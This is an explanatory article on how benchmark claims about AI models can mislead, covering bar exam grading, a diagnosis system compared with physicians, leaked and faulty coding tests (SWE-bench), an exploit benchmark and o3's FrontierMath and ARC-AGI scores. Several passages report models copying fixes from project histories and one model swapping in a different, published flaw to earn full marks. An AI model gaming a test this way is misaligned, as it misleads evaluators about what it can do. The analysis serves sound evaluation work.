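The written half is harder to trust. Official graders use a detailed marking guide for each question, are trained, and practise on 30 sample essays until they give consistent marks. The two researchers who marked GPT-4's essays, a law professor and a practising lawyer, compared them with "representative good answers" that state bar associations publish. Nobody knows what marks those answers received. The researchers also knew they were grading a model, although others who marked selected samples blind gave marks at least as high.

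The prompts and the scoring also differed from the real exam. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 each question one part at a time, lightly reworded, because both models they tried wrote more detailed answers that way. Human candidates get the whole question at once. The 140 points match a straight conversion of the average mark (4.2/6 × 200 = 140). Real examiners scale written marks against the multiple-choice scores, so the points a 4.2 earns depend on how well the other candidates wrote.

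Small marking errors have large effects on the percentile. Martínez considers the case where GPT-4's written score was nine points too high, about a quarter of a mark on the six-point scale. Correcting for this would lower GPT-4 from the 42nd to the 24th percentile on the written half among first-time takers and, by the calculation above, from the 62nd to about the 52nd overall. GPT-4's results on other writing exams give some reason to expect that its written score was too high. It scored between the 14th and 44th percentile on one Advanced Placement English exam, between the 8th and 22nd on another, and no better than GPT-3.5 on either.

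Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not copy the official grading process. In their defence, they say that they marked conservatively, published every answer so that readers could grade them again, and would need to be badly wrong to change the conclusion that GPT-4 passed. GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, so its average written mark would have to fall from 4.2 to below 3.4 for it to fail. Martínez agrees that only wildly inaccurate marks could change the pass to a fail. This defence supports the pass but does not affect Martínez's percentile estimate.

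### Percentiles and trend lines

A percentile is a poor measure of progress even with the right comparison group. In the same study, ChatGPT scored 213 and GPT-4 scored 297, a gain of 84 points that doesn't depend on who else took the exam. That gain is a rise from the 10th to the 90th percentile in OpenAI's figures, and from the 2nd to the 62nd in Martínez's estimates for first-time takers.

Equal gains in exam points also raise the percentile by less near the top. A later model that scored 30 points more than GPT-4 would move from the 62nd percentile to about the 88th among first-time takers, and another 30 points would take it only to the 98th. A forecaster who plotted percentiles would see progress slow sharply even though both gains were 30 points. It is safer to plot exam points and convert to a percentile at the end, for whichever group the forecast is about.

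### Physicians with and without reference books

Comparison groups can also be too weak because of the rules they work under. In June 2025 Microsoft announced MAI-DxO, which has one language model play a panel of five doctors who debate what to ask a patient, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

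*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how 21 physicians were tested. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. Like the AI system, each physician began with a two- or three-sentence case summary and typed questions and test orders to a language model that held the full file. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. They diagnosed 19.9% of cases correctly, and the best physician diagnosed 41%.

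The researchers told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. But doctors routinely look things up at work. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the physicians also had no textbooks, colleagues or specialists to consult. Nori and colleagues themselves called their physician results a "first-order approximation".

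The top score of 85.5% came from a version of the system that ran several simulated panels on each case and used another panel to pick the final answer, while each physician worked alone. A single panel without a spending limit scored 81.9%. The system's scores also cover all 304 cases, but the physicians saw only the 56 most recent. This difference did not favour the system, which tended to do better on those 56.

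The follow-up study came out in *Science* in October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). This time, some physicians could use textbooks and search the web. They diagnosed 36% of the hard cases correctly, compared with 22% for physicians without references and 83% for the system, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026).

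| | 2025 preprint | 2026 study, no references | 2026 study, with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | 22% | 36% |
| MAI-DxO | 85.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Gap in points | 66 | 61 | 47 |
| Ratio | 4.3 | 3.8 | 2.3 |

The 22% is close to the 2025 result, which suggests that the earlier physicians were not unusually weak. If the 2026 groups with and without references were otherwise comparable, the references closed 14 points of the 61-point gap between the physicians and the system.

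The headlines used the ratio, which fell more steeply than the gap. "Four times" in 2025 became "more than twice as accurate" in Revell's (2026) report, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. A ratio is very sensitive to the human score when that score is low. Raising the physicians' score from 22% to 36% cuts the ratio by about 40%, although they still miss nearly two-thirds of the cases.

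Allowing web searches also brought back the risk that led the researchers to ban them in 2025, which was that physicians could find the published cases online. Any who did would have raised the human score, so 36% if anything overstates how well generalists do alone. The system's lead over them therefore looks secure, as AlphaZero's did, though the original announcement overstated it.

Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian news report, notes that specialists or teams usually handle complex cases, and that neither took part in the comparison. Nori and colleagues had already asked in 2025 whether evaluators should compare an AI system with a single doctor or with a whole hospital. A whole hospital would be an awkward baseline on this test. Doctors eventually established the answer to each case, so the hospital's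 score would be close to 100% by construction.

The choice of cases matters as well. The 2025 cases included no healthy patients and few everyday illnesses, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that was not there. The 2026 study added cases from American emergency admissions, on which the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. That 33-point gap is half the size of the one Microsoft first announced. Microsoft has since begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

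## Checking whether the test had leaked: SWE-bench Verified

Microsoft's researchers kept physicians off the web because the test cases and their answers were online. Developers train language models on text from the web, so a model may have seen a public test during training, in which case its score reflects memory as well as skill. In February 2026 OpenAI gave two reasons for no longer reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of AI coding ability. One was this kind of leak, and the other was that many of the test's answer checks were wrong. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents the company's evidence.

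### How answers reach a model

A test leaks most directly when a model is trained on its items and their answers. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task gives the model a real bug report and the code from before the fix. The model writes a change, and hidden tests check it. The original fix, called the gold patch, is still in the project's public history, so a model trained on public code has probably been trained on the answers.

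Text related to a task can also leak its answer. One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description never explicitly asks for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the task and wrote in its reasoning that the parameter appeared in Django "around 4.1 or 4.2", a detail from Django's release notes. Removing every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would not have removed those notes.

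A model can also find the answer during the test, by searching the web or by reading later versions of the code. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped a related test, SWE-bench Pro, after finding that models copied solutions from projects' recorded histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes all project history after the date of the bug report, according to the notes to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Anyone comparing two scores should check whether both evaluators took both precautions.

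The last route is repeated tuning. A developer who trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score on a public test has fitted the model to that test, even if no test item was in the training data. Some tests deliberately allow a little of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of data science competitions in which a model may see its test score up to three times and improve its work in between. During ordinary development, nobody outside the company knows how many times developers checked the test score.

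### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to repair a faulty test. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible, so it audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and a second team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

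| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never gives that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original programmer fixed three bugs together. The description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the bug described and still failed.

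The 59.4% applies only to the tasks the engineers examined, which were ones a strong model had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full test's 500. That share is a minimum, because an audit of failures cannot find tests that let wrong solutions pass. Epoch AI had earlier judged the test's error rate to be relatively low, which is hard to reconcile with about one faulty task in six.

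If no model could solve the 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had gained over the previous six months. They do not explain that gain by themselves, because earlier models may have solved some of them too, and a model can sometimes guess the function name that a test expects.

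Later scores were well above the ceiling. A table in *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%, or about 470 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have solved about 50 of the 82 faulty ones. A score that high is reason to suspect a leak even before anyone probes the model, although a very good programmer who knew Django's conventions might pass some of those tests without one.

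### Two faults that pull in opposite directions

Faulty tests lower scores and leaks raise them, so a forecaster who hears only that the test is "broken" does not know whether to adjust the score up or down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can fix 85% of the 418 sound tasks and none of the faulty ones. It solves 355 of the 500 tasks and scores 71%, 14 points too low. If it has memorized hidden details that let it pass 31 of the faulty tasks, it scores 77%. If it has also memorized fixes for 40 sound tasks it could not otherwise solve, the errors cancel and it scores 85%.

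The two errors would probably not offset each other as well in the next model's score. The faulty tests lower scores by roughly the same amount every year, but each new model trains on a web that contains more copies and discussions of the benchmark, which raises scores by a growing amount. A trend line through the scores is therefore too steep.

Memorization also raises scores most on the problems with the worst tests. Even a skilled model can't work out a function name that the description leaves out, unless it has read the original fix. OpenAI found evidence of this, since models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass its underspecified tests.

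### Ways to find a leak, and what they miss

OpenAI looked for memorised answers by having one model question another. GPT-5 received each task's description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw details out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could change its approach after every reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information came out. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, so a second judge checked the strongest cases for hints from GPT-5.

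All three models reproduced some of the material. Given a fragment of one task description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix from the task's ID alone. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many tasks each model knew, so its probing shows that the test leaked but not how much of it.

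*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted the tasks that showed signs of a leak. Human experts gave each model a task's number and a few pieces of its description, then revealed more pieces one round at a time, noting whenever the model produced a specific detail they had not yet revealed. Every model showed clear signs of a leak on more than 65% of tasks, and each recalled the fix itself or details of the tests on more than 18%. The 18% is the safer figure for memorised answers, because the 65% includes cases where a model only named the right file, which anyone who knows Django well might do.

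Probing can also miss a leak, because a model that cannot reproduce a fix may still do better for having seen it in training.

Test makers can guard against leaks in advance by putting a unique marker, usually called a canary string, in every file and asking AI developers to discard any document that contains it. If a model can later complete the string, some of those files were probably in its training data. OpenAI recommends strict use of canary strings, along with password protection for published tests. But a canary string protects only the files that contain it. Django's own code and release notes do not contain one, and neither does a blog post that discusses a task. The method also depends on developers filtering their data.

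Another way to check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training data ends. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on SWE-bench Verified and on 110 tasks that SWE-rebench, a regularly updated test, had collected after the model came out. The model scored 46.8% on the old tasks and 17.3% on the new ones. It could have memorized some of the old tasks, or the new ones could be harder.

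A new parallel test can control for difficulty by matching that of the original. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems. They matched the number of steps in the solutions, the size of the answers and the rate at which people solved the problems. Some families of models, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on the new problems at almost every model size. The largest drop was 13 points in the first version of the paper and 8 in a later one. Scores for the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, fell little.

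The leading models may still have seen GSM8K, but remembering the answers would barely help a model that can already solve nearly every problem. Memory helped strong models more on SWE-bench Verified, because some tasks were close to impossible without it.

Newly written tests can also leak. According to Epoch AI, the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding test, were written from scratch, and their solutions were never submitted to the projects concerned. That keeps the answers out of the projects' public histories, but the test can still leak once people publish and discuss the tasks.

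### How many points a leak adds

With an old test and a fresh one, the inflation can be estimated with the help of a reference model that cannot have seen either. The reference model shows how much harder the fresh test is. The correction works better on odds than on percentages, where the odds of a score p are p / (1 − p):

expected odds on the old test = model's odds on the fresh test × (reference's odds on the old test / reference's odds on the fresh test)

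In an invented example, a model scores 80% on the old test and 55% on the fresh one, while a reference model scores 40% and 30%. The reference model's odds of success are 0.67 and 0.43, so the old test is easier by a factor of 1.56. Multiplying the first model's fresh-test odds of 1.22 by 1.56 gives 1.90, or an expected score of 66% on the old test without the leak. The model scored 80%, so the leak added about 14 points, and the other 11 points of the gap come from difficulty.

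Simple subtraction gives almost the same answer, because the reference model lost 10 points and 25 − 10 = 15. The results differ more when the reference model is weak. If it scored 10% and 5%, subtraction would put the leak at 20 points, while the odds method would give an expected score of 72% and a leak of 8 points. Subtraction fails in this case because a model near zero has few points to lose, however much harder the test becomes.

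The odds method assumes a Rasch model, in which a task's difficulty and an AI model's ability add up on the log-odds scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* fitted one to 36,289 results from 68 systems. In pairs of unseen results, one a success and one a failure, the fitted model gave the success the higher probability about 85% of the time. The assumption is therefore a reasonable approximation for coding tests.

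A good reference model for SWE-bench Verified is hard to find. The bug fixes date from 2023 or earlier, so a model that had certainly not been trained on them would be too old to solve many of the tasks.

Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by disguising the tasks. They reworded the bug reports, reordered the code and rewrote the code around each bug without changing what that code did. They also renamed the projects' files and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The bug and the tests stayed the same, and the software translated the model's changes back before grading them.

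| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

The Gemini row covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak, so its drop probably overstates the effect on the full test.

The disguise might have made the tasks harder. To check, the researchers applied it to the 110 newer tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.3% with and without it. This suggests that about 11 of the 29.5 points between its scores on the old and new tasks came from familiarity, and that the newer tasks are harder. A forecaster who attributed the whole gap to the leak would have corrected for more than twice the leak's likely effect.

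The check is weaker than it looks, though, because the model solved only 19 of the 110 new tasks (17.3%). If the disguise had cut its odds on these tasks by as much as it did on the old ones, it would have solved about 13. Chance can hide a difference of six tasks, since rerunning a model on the same tasks often changes several results.

Renaming alone caused most of the drop, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points for the three models the researchers tested this way. Rewording the bug reports lowered the score of one of those models by 2 points and did not lower the scores of the other two. The models seem to rely more on knowing the code than on the wording of the test. In one Django task, a model took 37 steps with the familiar names and 217 with the new ones, and wrote the same fix both times.

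Programmers who work on Django every day have the same advantage, and nobody considers it cheating. The original scores are therefore better for predicting how models will do on popular open-source projects, while the disguised scores are better for predicting how they will do on a company's private code, which they have never seen.

### The ExploitBench rebuild

For one of its own records, OpenAI did build a fresh test, a version of ExploitBench with newer flaws. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0% on it. Those scores are accurate, but the two tests differ in more than the age of the flaws, so the fall does not measure contamination.

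The original test, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the vulnerable code and the patch that fixed it, and has 300 turns to build an attack. Software checks how many of 16 steps the model reaches, from running the faulty line to running arbitrary code. Lee and Brumley published their test environments and the transcripts of public models' attempts, so later models could have been trained on worked examples as well as old security reports.

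OpenAI says in the system card that contamination may have inflated the 100%, and gives an example. On one task, Astra could not build a working attack from the flaw it had been given. It then recalled a different, published flaw from 2024, used that instead, and received full marks.

The first difference is the scoring rule. On the original test, OpenAI scored each flaw by the best of five attempts and gave partial credit for intermediate steps. For the newer set, it describes the results as how often the model ran arbitrary code, which is the last step. A score of 39.0% on 20 flaws equals 7.8 flaws, so it cannot be a count of flaws solved and looks like an average over repeated attempts. If so, scoring the newer set by the best of five attempts would give between 39%, if Astra always succeeded on some flaws and never on the rest, and 92%, if it had the same 39% chance on every flaw.

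OpenAI notes that some of the 20 newer flaws may not allow an attacker to run arbitrary code under the test's rules, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%.

OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% on the new set to the 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% for a run that hit fewer limits. With the higher figure, Astra's score is about three and a half times Sol's instead of seven times.

Results on the newer set show that Astra can attack flaws that came to light after its training data ended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also found two previously unknown flaws in the process. Without a reference model that had seen neither set, nobody can say how much of the 61 points came from memorization.

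### The successor that also failed

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a wider range of projects. OpenAI's probing had found fewer leaks in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. One day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared with an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks.

The most common fault that audit found was tests that were too lenient. One task was to let users register on a forum without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task had a test that rejected correct solutions. The original programmers had written an "is not one of" check that behaved like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied their mistaken test, so a model had to make the same mistake to pass.

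In May 2026 several news reports said that SWE-bench Pro marked answers wrongly. Their source was an audit by Datacurve, the company that makes DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each test, ran 10 model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each solution worked. SWE-bench Pro rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. The exact rates deserve some caution because the sample was small and Datacurve was comparing a competitor's test with its own.

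These error rates can be turned into a correction. If a model truly solves a share p of the tasks, its reported score should be

0.76p + 0.085 × (1 − p) = 0.085 + 0.675p.

A reported 23.3% then corresponds to a true 22%, and a reported 54.2% to a true 68%. Reported scores are too low for strong models and slightly too high for weak ones, which would make progress look slower than it was.

But a perfect model could score only 76% under this formula, and by the time of OpenAI's next audit the best models had reached 80.3%. Either Datacurve's sample made the test look harsher than it is, or strong models were passing faulty tests for reasons other than solving the problem correctly. They could have remembered details or copied from project histories, as Artificial Analysis had found some models doing.

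OpenAI published that audit in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken, and a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the whole test was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

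The engineers' most common complaint about 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests checked too little. Most of the other faults make tests reject correct solutions. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI did not estimate how much of that rise was real.

### Whether leaked scores still rank models correctly

People who keep using a leaked test often argue that every model had the same chance to see it, so the ranking holds even if the scores are too high. The evidence supports this for large gaps. DeepSeek-v4-Flash stayed far ahead of GPT 5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini on the disguised tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

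Small leads reversed between tests. GPT-5.4-mini led GPT 5.1 by 2.2 points on the original tasks but trailed by 0.6 on the disguised ones. Opus 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified but trailed by 0.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Differences this small are within the noise on either test, so each pair is better described as tied than as having swapped places.

The reply also holds only if the leak helped every model equally, and GSM1k is evidence against that. Phi and Mistral models lost points on the fresh problems while the leading models barely did, so the old test had made Phi and Mistral look closer to the leaders than they were. Chen and colleagues' models lost 6 to 14 points. A ranking is most likely to be wrong when one developer filters its training data carefully and another does not.

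A forecaster needs to know the size of the gap between models as well as their ranking. Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by 13 points on Verified and 24 on Pro. A buyer would pick the same model from either test, but someone estimating the pace of progress from the two models' scores would get a rate nearly twice as high from Pro.

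## Checking the version, the compute and the number of attempts: o3 on FrontierMath

SWE-bench Verified leaked because its answers were public. FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI built, avoids this by keeping all but a few of its several hundred problems private. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. The model must submit an exact answer, often a large integer, which software can check.

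On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had scored above about 2%. BusinessGhana quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying on the launch livestream that the company got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses to answer questions, rather than the power used to train it. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own measurement of about 10% two days later.

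OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch's. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI had announced o3 with two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Most coverage repeated only the higher score. Under ordinary settings, o3 improved on earlier models by a factor of about five, while the higher score implied a factor of more than twelve.

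### Why the two scores differed

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible explanations: OpenAI may have used more compute, a stronger harness or a different set of problems. After the release, it also became clear that the model had changed.

ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, announced that the public o3 was "a different model", tuned for chat and products, and that every compute setting on sale was smaller than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said on a livestream that the company had optimised the released version for cost and speed, so it might show "disparities" on benchmarks. The version did change, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much that lowered the FrontierMath score.

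The evidence for compute is also strong. Besides Chen's remark, OpenAI (2025) wrote in its release post that if it let o3 think longer, "its performance keeps climbing", while the version in ChatGPT typically answered in under a minute. Epoch AI's harness cut a model off after 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Epoch raised that limit tenfold in November 2025 because more and more models were hitting it.

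The change in the problem set cannot explain the whole gap. OpenAI ran o3 on 180 problems and Epoch on 290. OpenAI's score of 25.2% means o3 solved about 45 problems. If the old problems stayed in the larger set and o3 failed all 110 new ones, it would still have scored 45/290, or 15.5%. Epoch also removed ten problems from the set to publish as examples. Even if those 45 included all ten, the remaining 35 would give a score of 12%.

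Evidence about OpenAI's harness comes mostly from a smaller model, o3-mini. At the model's release on 31 January 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that it solved more than 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when prompted to use a Python tool. Epoch measured 11%. Python access is unlikely to explain the gap, since Epoch's harness also lets models run Python code. An easier mix of problems is also unlikely to explain it, because OpenAI reported 28% on the hardest tier alone.

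Glazer had the written reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run and described it as extremely long. The model argued with itself, caught many of its own errors and backtracked until it found a solution it was confident in. Glazer was "pretty sure" that no member of the public could get that performance from the model. OpenAI had labelled its figures provisional, and the chart in the same post showed scores without tools.

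This evidence makes long reasoning the most likely main cause of the gap, with the change of version adding to it for o3. Forecasters can use both scores if they keep them separate. The 25% belongs in an estimate of what OpenAI could do internally in December 2024 with a very large budget, and the 10% in an estimate of what a customer could do the following April.

### Who paid for the test

Mathematicians learned that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath while they were arguing about what o3's score meant. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the connection became public on the day OpenAI announced o3, in a footnote to the fifth revision of Epoch's paper. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the funding. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

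Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of Epoch's arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and had access to the statements and solutions. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch was still finishing a held-out set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions.

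The contract also required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could name the company publicly. Epoch asked for permission before it launched FrontierMath in November 2024 and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch had still been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and it conceded that it should have done so systematically. It also conceded that its announcement of the partnership left out who owned the problems and who could see them. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part.

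When OpenAI announced o3's score, the only protection against contamination was the company's verbal agreement not to train on the problems. Glazer believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out set.

The later scores give some reason to doubt that o3 had memorised answers. A memorised answer needs little reasoning, so it should help a model about equally in Epoch's harness and OpenAI's, but o3-mini's scores in the two differed by a factor of three. A few of the points in the 10% could still have come from memory.

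Later models allow a more direct check of whether having the solutions raised OpenAI's scores. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it had the statements of all 290 private problems in the main set and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the 53 whose solutions Epoch held back. Because the second group has only 53 problems, the 95% range for the difference is wide, from a score about 5 points higher on the held-out problems to one about 25 points lower. The result is therefore consistent with the solutions giving no advantage or a large one.

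On Tier 4, a separate set of 48 harder problems, the difference went the other way. OpenAI had 28 of the problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved 18% and 50%, as Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports. The held-out problems may be easier, but if access to the answers had helped much, the models should have scored higher on the 28 problems OpenAI had.

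### The same model at two prices

On FrontierMath, version, compute and harness all changed together. The effect of compute is easier to isolate on ARC-AGI-1, the first of ARC Prize's puzzle tests, because ARC Prize ran the December version of o3 at two compute levels. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports 6 samples (complete runs) per puzzle at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher. Four months later, *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) added the released model's scores.

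| Version of o3 | Setting | Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| April 2025 | Low effort | 41% | |
| April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% | |

At the higher compute level, o3 solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $450,000 or so, which is nearly $40,000 for each additional puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

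The costs also depend on an assumed price per token. ARC Prize first put the lower-compute run on 400 public puzzles at $6,677, a figure that Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* repeats, and later changed it to $66,772. Both figures are for the same 111 million tokens. OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so ARC Prize first used about $60 per million tokens and then the price of another model, o1-pro, which was ten times higher. In December 2025 it switched to $80 per million. The choice of price determines whether the run that scored 75.7% met the public leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit. That run used 33.5 million tokens, which cost $2,680 at $80 per million and about $20,000 at the o1-pro price.

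The released model scored more than 20 points below even the cheaper December run. ARC Prize lists several reasons for the gap besides compute. OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of the test's public training puzzles but had not directly trained the released one on them. It had also added image input and tuned the released model for products. Since all of these changed at once, the drop does not measure the effect of any one of them.

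ARC Prize also tested the released o3 at high effort, but the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, or about 30 puzzles. That percentage is close to the December record, but it is misleading because most of the results are missing and the puzzles that came back early were easier. ARC Prize kept the run off its leaderboard.

### How much extra attempts add

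o3's 1,024 samples raise the question of what a developer gains by letting a model try many times. The simplest case is the best-of-k score. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.25 and five attempts, this gives 1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76, so a model that solves a quarter of the tasks in one attempt would solve about three quarters of them in five.

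Real models gain far less, because attempts at the same task are correlated. If a model fails a problem once, the problem is probably hard for it, and it will probably fail again. The formula treats every task as equally hard. Suppose instead that the model solves half of the tasks 50% of the time and never solves the others. Its single-attempt score is still 25%, but its best-of-five score is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 48%.

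Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) measured the effect of repeated attempts by running GPT-5 on 290 FrontierMath problems 32 times. OpenAI also ran ChatGPT Agent, which can search the web, 16 times, and Epoch graded the answers.

| Attempts | Formula, starting from 29% | GPT-5, measured | ChatGPT Agent, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 27% |
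| 2 | 50% | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 75% | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 94% | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | over 99% | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | over 99% | 46% | |

GPT-5 solved 85 problems with one attempt and 101 with two. The second attempt solved 16 of the 205 problems the first had missed, or 8%, while the formula assumes 29%. Each doubling of attempts added about one percentage point less than the previous one, and Epoch expected the score to level off below 50%. To check this, Epoch sampled ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran the model 100 more times on each, but it solved none of them.

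The effect on o3-mini was similar. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives its score with eight attempts as 20%. If its score with one attempt was about 10%, the formula would have predicted 57%. Anyone converting between best-of-k and single-attempt scores should therefore use measured data from the same test. Inverting the formula would make the single-attempt score much too low. For example, it would convert GPT-5's 43% with eight attempts to about 7%.

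Best-of-k is a fair measure when the user can easily recognise a correct answer and pays for all the attempts. A programmer with reliable tests can generate ten solutions and keep one that passes, and an attacker needs only one exploit that works. Someone who asks for a medical diagnosis usually can't tell which of ten answers is right, so only the single-attempt score applies.

The test must also be hard to pass by guessing. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions is right 25% of the time and, as in the worked example above, would score 76% on best-of-five without knowing anything. FrontierMath's answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are rare.

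Best-of-k scores can also help forecasters predict later results. Epoch argued that after a model has solved a problem even once, later models are more likely to solve it reliably. By October 2025, models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, while the best single run had solved 29%. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on the same test. The 57% figure predicted that score better than the single-run record did, but one case is weak evidence for a general rule.

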